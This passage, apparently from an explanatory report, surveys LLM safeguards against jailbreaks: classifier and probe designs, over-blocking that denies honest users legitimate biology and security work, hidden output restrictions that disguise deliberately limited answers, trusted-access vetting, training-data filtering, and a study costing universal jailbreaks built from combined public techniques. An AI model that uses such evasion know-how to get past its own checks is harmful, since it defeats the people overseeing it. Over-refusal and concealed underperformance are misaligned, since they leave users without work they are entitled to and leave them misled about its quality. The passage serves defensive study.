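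This was a large improvement with tolerable drawbacks, but the test was easier than a real attack. The researchers generated the jailbreaks in advance, mostly by combining known techniques, and nobody adapted them to the second version's responses. The low refusal figure also applied to classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the same methods with the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. A developer that covers more subjects will probably block more harmless requests.

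### The January 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless prompt. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Both methods worked because separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer, and neither compared the two.

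The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but the safeguards cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers then added a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to the main one. The smaller classifier could flag requests liberally because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal.

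In the final version, a probe does the first screening. It combines the activations from all the model's layers into a long list of numbers ψ and computes

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

W holds a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that the probe does not flag a harmless answer because of one odd word.

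The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost of safeguards (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
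| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the safeguards now need less computing. Anthropic says they add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave a model unguarded. The company also reports 87% fewer refusals of harmless requests, but that compares the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt and tested the older design, and the reduction from that version's rate is only about a third. Two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

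The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. With so few vulnerabilities found, chance could explain the difference.

Other developers use similar designs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a second, more compute-intensive one only if it does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, cites earlier work in which a probe backed by a language model performed nearly as well as the language model alone, while using little more compute than the probe.

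The main impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues does not apply to probes, because probes read a model's internals. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model could also add a probe, but a user who runs a downloaded copy can leave it out.

### How layers multiply

Suppose, hypothetically, that refusal training lets through 50% of an attacker's prompts, and a classifier and a probe each let through 10%. If the three layers fail independently, 0.5% of prompts get past all of them (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). The attacker then succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, even though no single layer stops more than 90% of prompts.

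If instead 80% of the prompts that fool the classifier also fool the probe, the share that gets through rises to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 4%. That is eight times the earlier share, even though each layer on its own is as good as before. At worst, every prompt that fools the classifier also fools the other two layers, and the three together let through 10%, the same as the classifier alone.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of their defence added, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to 16% of these prompts, and refusal training reduced that only slightly, to 14%. Adding a prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, about a seventh of what it had been, and adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5%, about a quarter of what remained. The starting rate of 16% was low, probably because red-teamers had altered their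 questions so much to get past the filters that even an unguarded model often gave no dangerous answer.

Layers of different kinds are less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The larger classifier's scores matched the probe's less closely than they matched the smaller classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute. A developer therefore gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another of the same kind.

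Multiplying the layers' failure rates still overstates the protection, because attackers keep adjusting a prompt until it works, which favours methods that beat several layers at once. People who copy a published method also have better odds than the first attacker, because the same prompt will usually beat the same filters. To stop them, the developer has to notice what an account is doing, or learn of the jailbreak and retrain the classifiers before many people have used it.

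### Fable 5's safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the threshold so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look fairly innocent. It also limits weak jailbreaks, which make a request look only slightly safer and so work only on requests already close to the threshold. With a wide margin, the blocked requests closest to the threshold are mostly harmless, so these jailbreaks unlock little of value. A universal jailbreak gets past the margin and unlocks the harmful requests too.

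Widening a classifier's margin mostly affects honest users because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 500 honest requests. If the developer widens the margin to catch 99, the false positive rate rises to 2% and the classifier blocks about 20,000 honest requests. That is more than 2,000 extra honest requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught. This may be worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone start an epidemic, but clearly not if it could only produce an obscene joke.

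The safeguards had the widest safety margin in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, so Anthropic chose to release the model for other uses in the meantime.

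In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests after rewriting the rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. The company had therefore come to judge most of the biology requests it had diverted as acceptable. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. The update still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

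### The burden on honest users

Critics object that these layers mostly inconvenience people who mean no harm. Many users complained about Fable 5. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written by an advocate of open models, described the biology and cybersecurity filters as sensitive and potentially frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent. Anthropic cited complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of their strength. But complaints from honest users show only that the filters block a lot, not that they stop attackers.

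Independent testers found the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of 93.18%. When the testers counted its refusals as wrong answers, it fell to 94th with 55.56%. Because these are exam questions, the result shows how severely a broad filter can limit a model's usefulness in the subjects it covers. In Anthropic's apps, users would have received an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal, which reduces the loss but does not remove it.

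Security researchers have a more serious complaint, because blocking their work could leave software less safe. Like Moussouris, Anthropic considered the code-repair jailbreak reported in June to be routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A developer under pressure to close every reported gap may therefore block work that it considers safe.

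Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. Anthropic blocks penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, because a criminal might make the same request. The text of the request may not show who is asking or whether the systems' owner has agreed. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 for this work, with access through a verification programme.

Some users also objected to hidden restrictions that Fable 5 had at launch on work that could help build leading AI models. Because the restrictions were hidden, users could not tell a deliberately limited answer from the model's best work. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined open-source researchers in criticising the restrictions. Anthropic apologised, made them visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

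Anthropic replies that broad filters let it offer the rest of the model's abilities to everyone without waiting for more precise filters. Its early data, which Interconnects quotes, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes the many users who never ask about biology or security, so it is weak evidence of how often fallbacks affect the specialists who complained. Anthropic proposes to lift some of the filters for those specialists once it has checked who they are.

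## The case for keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public

A third group agrees with the critics that someone will eventually beat any filter, but rejects the conclusion that developers may as well publish the weights. On this view, developers should not put very dangerous abilities behind a public interface. A jailbreak can draw out only abilities the model has, and only for people who can send it a prompt. Developers can therefore reserve their most capable models for users they have vetted, an arrangement called trusted access, and leave dangerous knowledge out of the models they sell to everyone. Governments can test a model before release, when the developer can still decide who gets it.

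### Trusted access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, but gave it only to a group of more than 40 technology firms and other institutions for defensive work, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic said it had not yet built the safeguards a public release would need, and knew of no other developer that had. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). Most people therefore could not try to jailbreak the model.

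In June, Anthropic loosened the arrangement by releasing Fable 5 to everyone and giving Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so that each group of specialists would get only the abilities its work required.

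This split protects less than the April arrangement did. The public model, Fable 5, has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its classifiers, so a universal jailbreak could in principle reach them. Trusted access mainly gives professionals another route to what the classifiers block, which makes it easier for Anthropic to keep the blocks in place for everyone else. Anthropic expected to block penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 until it had "better controls to limit access to known good actors". The current models follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations can apply for access through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

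### How developers vet users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
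| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of what they do by default.

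OpenAI has a similar programme, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted when Mythos 5 came out. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers more advanced security testing and is generally open only to organisations. Each tier applies to particular models. For example, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires further approval.

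Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the credential must be impossible to copy off the device.

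### Stolen, borrowed and fraudulent access

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they were a handful of people in a private Discord chat, and that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. They had access before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. They used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

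The group did not need a jailbreak. Trusted access requires developers to recognise harmful people instead of harmful requests, and a model with fewer safeguards gives an impostor more help than the public version would. A physical key makes a stolen password much harder to use, but does little against an approved user who lends out the key or an employee who misuses legitimate access. Someone with a convincing false identity or a front company could pass the checks and receive their own key. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have certain security controls, including background checks for the higher tiers. OpenAI concedes that its vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

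Leaks also become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose that 500 organisations each have 75 approved users, and that one user in 10,000 lends or sells access each year. That would produce about four leaks a year on average, with about a 2% chance of a year without any.

Still, a leaked account usually does less damage than a published jailbreak, because only the few people who hold it can use it and the developer can close it once somebody notices. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved firms use the model to serve customers without giving those customers access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the approved partner, which reviews the findings with the customer. Under Anthropic's version for managed services, customers never prompt the model or see its raw output. This lets more organisations benefit while adding fewer accounts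 that someone could steal.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that a jailbreak cannot extract it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

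The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used at the end of training. In a milder version, they restored flagged documents in the second set that a small classifier labeled harmless, which cut the share removed from that set to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

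O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

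The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. The researchers admit that this is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. They think good training material may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, because the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce.

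Two later papers, both using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, suggest that developers can do better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed learning of the unwanted subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have, and the effect grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to get worse at the subject while it learned everything else. Attackers then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Both papers tested models far smaller than Fable 5.

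Filtering has a more basic weakness, because an attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented much of this. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

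How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. If a search engine can find the missing document, the model may add little. The danger is greater if the attacker has the documents but cannot understand or combine them, since a capable model could help with that. Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to jailbreak.

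Closed developers could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a restricted database only for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a technique that produces two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. Either method would protect the public model better than the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does, because a jailbreak of the public model would unlock much less.

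### Government testing before release

The current US approach to testing rests on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

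Testing helps protect against jailbreaks only if the developer responds to the results by fixing a safeguard, delaying the release or limiting who gets the model. It therefore matters whether officials test the safeguards as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards.

Thirty days is also a short time to find every weakness, and people will keep inventing jailbreaks after the testers finish. The order's test covers hacking but not biology, and developers can decline to take part. Testing gives another group access to an unreleased model, which is presumably why the order calls for protection against insider threats.

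Officials have influenced releases without formal power to block them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thorough the tests are or what happens when a model does badly.

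### The cost to defenders

Security researchers' complaint about blocked work applies here too, since people without approval still can't use the tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic is widening access in other ways, by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and offering $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic also aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days.

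That helps with finding and fixing flaws more than with testing defences by attacking them. Anthropic is falling behind its two-week target for Red Team Access because of high demand, and independent researchers cannot apply for that tier. Approved users can also lose access through a company's error. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing more than a month's approved access this way, then failing the new check. OpenAI has acknowledged the error and apologised, but its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

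### Large firms and favoured countries

The rules for advanced access also suit established companies. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. A talented newcomer working alone cannot meet those conditions. Access can depend on location too. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after a US export-control order in June, a group of American organisations got it back first.

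Defenders of vetting can point out that Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries and that the lower tiers accept individuals. They can also argue that accepting weaker evidence would make fraud easier. A reputation that takes years to build is useful evidence because an impostor cannot easily fake it, but honest newcomers have not had time to build one.

### Who decides

Vetting also lets a few companies, and increasingly one government, decide who may use the most capable systems. Anthropic can restrict or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours voluntary testing, warns that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power".

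The June order creates no such choke point in law. It rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without authority from Congress. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The release of GPT-5.6 supports that description, because a company that fears the government's displeasure may comply even without a legal duty. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the framework's secrecy.

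Anthropic replies that governments should write the rules into law, apply them equally to all leading developers and follow a transparent process. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit abuse, but someone would still control the list. Publishing the weights would remove that power, but would also permanently give everyone the dangerous ability.

### When general ability brings the dangerous ability with it

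The most difficult objection, which extends Moussouris's point about fixing bugs, is that developers may be unable to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's importance for cybersecurity to its strong coding and reasoning skills. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but not everything that teaches a model to understand software.

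Filtering can remove biological facts from a model's training data, but a model that reasons well may work out some of what is missing. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology, although it had not explicitly trained Mythos 5 for this task. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues tested what much weaker models could recall, so they do not show how much a stronger model could work out.

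Trusted access avoids this problem, because a developer can withhold a whole model without having to separate its abilities. But ordinary models keep improving. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, and its results for the later Opus 5.5, a model it sells more widely, were higher on all three of the specialist tests it published once it switched off the safeguards:

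| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% |

To keep these abilities from the public entirely, a developer would have to hold back each new general-purpose model that reached the same level, and the public would also lose that model's help with ordinary programming and research. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for about two months, then released a model of the same class to everyone and went back to relying on classifiers.

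## Whether published jailbreaks still work on current closed models

In mid-2026, whether jailbreak methods available online still got past a closed model's safeguards depended mainly on which company made the model. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

### Building attacks from public parts

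The team first collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from research papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. It devised a few itself. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack and must accompany one of those 23. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, even with rules about which ones fit together.

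The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from pieces that tend to work in practice. Both sets used all 23 core pieces about equally, so neither relied on a single strong trick. Some attacks included a scripted follow-up message, but nobody adjusted an attack in response to a model's answers.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for specific technical information with little or no legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers also put every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request harmfully, and Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests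 harmfully. Nearly all the successes in the main test therefore came from the jailbreaks rather than lax rules.

Running every combination on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team eliminated weak combinations in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. The team ran only the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted them as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%.

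Automated graders scored the answers. To check them, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, then blindly re-reviewed every answer where their labels differed from the graders' scores. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Two models that broke and two that held

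| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 95% range | Among 500 expert combinations | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 5.0–8.0% | 385 (77.0%) | 73.1–80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 1.1–2.8% | 231 (46.2%) | 41.9–50.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0–0.38% | 0 | 0–0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0–0.38% | 0 | 0–0.76% |

The ranges are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a rate from a sample. A random combination of known pieces worked about once in 16 tries on Grok 4.5 and once in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's combinations worked 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so someone with similar experience could expect to break Grok 4.5 on the first or second try.

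The expert found no new kinds of weakness. Expert combinations did best on the same models and in the same areas as random combinations, but they were much more likely to work in three or more areas. Most random combinations worked in only one.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every combination. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. A separate leaderboard from the security company F5, *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), similarly ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

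### Exact prompts and reusable methods

Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact wording of published prompts, so they mostly rebuilt the ideas behind them as new, general prompts that could work with any request. Their results therefore show how long published methods keep working, but not how well the original prompts work when pasted in unchanged.

Older evidence supports this distinction. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, Shen and colleagues restored much of the best jailbreaks' effectiveness by changing a tenth of the words. A company can block a known jailbreak prompt fairly easily by adding it and close variants to a classifier's training data. Blocking the underlying method is harder, because it can be worded in many ways, some of which resemble what ordinary users write.

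Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that most of the jailbreak techniques fail on their own but get past many safeguards when combined. A developer that tests its model against each known technique separately could therefore miss that the model is vulnerable to combinations of them. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

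Exact prompts also stop working only if somebody patches the model against them. *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked word for word on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Old public jailbreaks are therefore likely to be unreliable for people who can only copy and paste them, provided the closed model's developer keeps up with them. A newly posted one may work until the developer reacts. People who can adapt a method had enough public material in July to unlock Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most requests in several dangerous areas. Even reworked and recombined public methods failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The critics' claim that public jailbreaks defeat closed access was largely right about two of the four companies in this test and wrong about the other two.

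### The meaning of zero

If a test of n random combinations finds no successes, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 1,000 this is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or 0.38%. The share of combinations that work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably no more than about a sixteenth of the share that worked on Grok 4.5. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

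But the test cannot rule out that as many as 380,000 of the 100 million combinations of the same public pieces (0.38%) would work on the two strongest models. At that rate, an attacker who picked combinations at random would need about 260 tries on average to find one that works.

The calculation also covers only random draws from this toolkit, so it gives no limit for techniques outside the 67 or for combinations another expert might choose. The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps changing the prompt based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because they cost too much to run across so many combinations, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The tests covered chat through an API but not agents that use tools, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

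The zeros are more convincing because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with medium reasoning in the first stage, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting probably made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to attack. Grading errors also seem unlikely to explain the zeros. The labellers read 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 and, after the second look, found no successful jailbreaks. However, without any successes in those answers, the team could measure how often the graders miss real ones only on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

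A model with no known universal jailbreak may still help with a particular dangerous task. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators got a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours. Two gave information on building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information on attacking the electrical grid with a drone or firearms.

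The GAO tested each service on only one scenario, so its results show narrow failures, not universal jailbreaks. It chose the services by their popularity in April, which suggests that it tested Claude models older than Fable 5. Some of what it obtained was planning detail, such as targets, locations and timing, which filters designed around weapons science may not cover. Still, this may be all that someone planning one attack needs, and a leaderboard that counts universal jailbreaks would not record it.

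### The price of a universal jailbreak

By FAR.AI's best-known figures, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that the whole search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

This is a crude measure, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be variations on one idea. The study's appendix therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Any that survive go through a test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is

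cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the share of combinations that pass the quick first test, N is the number of combinations available, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R equals 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks.

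Outside biology, neither model had a universal jailbreak, and this method puts the cost of breaking them at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the quick test would pay up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini. These figures are several times higher than the headline ones, but most people with a serious plan could still afford them. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break under every setting the team tried, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

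The ranking of areas is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest area, at $24. By the one-at-a-time method, cyberattacks cost $206, the most of the four areas in which Grok broke, possibly because many of the cyberattack jailbreaks resembled one another.

For the models on which no combination worked, FAR.AI says an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000. This figure needs more caution than the others because W is zero for these models, so the formula gives no finite answer. The team instead sets W to about 3, the largest number still plausible at 95% confidence after a search with no successes. The result is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in 20 would find one within 17 tries.

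The study also gives the same floor, $14,200, for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker runs the quick test first. Under the formula, both the price of requests and the quick test should change the cost. The floor is therefore best read as the limit of what the study could measure, not as evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong or that Grok 4.5 matches them in biology.

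These prices cover only API fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and can keep sending harmful requests without losing the account. However, an attacker who only wants answers does not need to prove that a jailbreak works on three-quarters of a test set, and experience shortens the search considerably.

### Stronger protection in biology

Safeguards also varied within a single company's model. With no jailbreak applied, Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked a harmful request before the model produced anything. Averaged over the technical and the openly malicious requests, the shares were:

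| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI evidently had filters that recognised most harmful biology requests, but had not applied anything similar to explosives or cyberattacks. OpenAI's system let through most requests about chemicals and explosives at this stage, yet no jailbreak was universal in either area, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have protected it.

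Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Biology also has a clearer line between harmless and dangerous questions. In chemistry, for example, international conventions already name the main weapons, but knowledge of how to make them overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

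Companies also differ in how much priority they give to jailbreaks. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considered serious universal jailbreaks to developers, one treated the problem as its highest priority and another replied that it was "not on our roadmap". He did not name either company.

The good results in biology are somewhat less certain than they look, because the graders missed a third of the real successes there. If they had missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would have scored only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors cannot have been spread that evenly, since ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 reached the threshold in biology. But the errors could easily have kept other jailbreaks that worked on most requests below it.

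All four models refused every openly malicious request without a jailbreak. Surprisingly, jailbreaks got the models to answer these requests almost as easily as the technical ones. Gleave's charitable explanation was that developers see little point in defending against stated intent when an attacker can leave it out. He thought such defenses would matter more in long projects, where people find it harder to hide what they are doing.

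### A minimum standard

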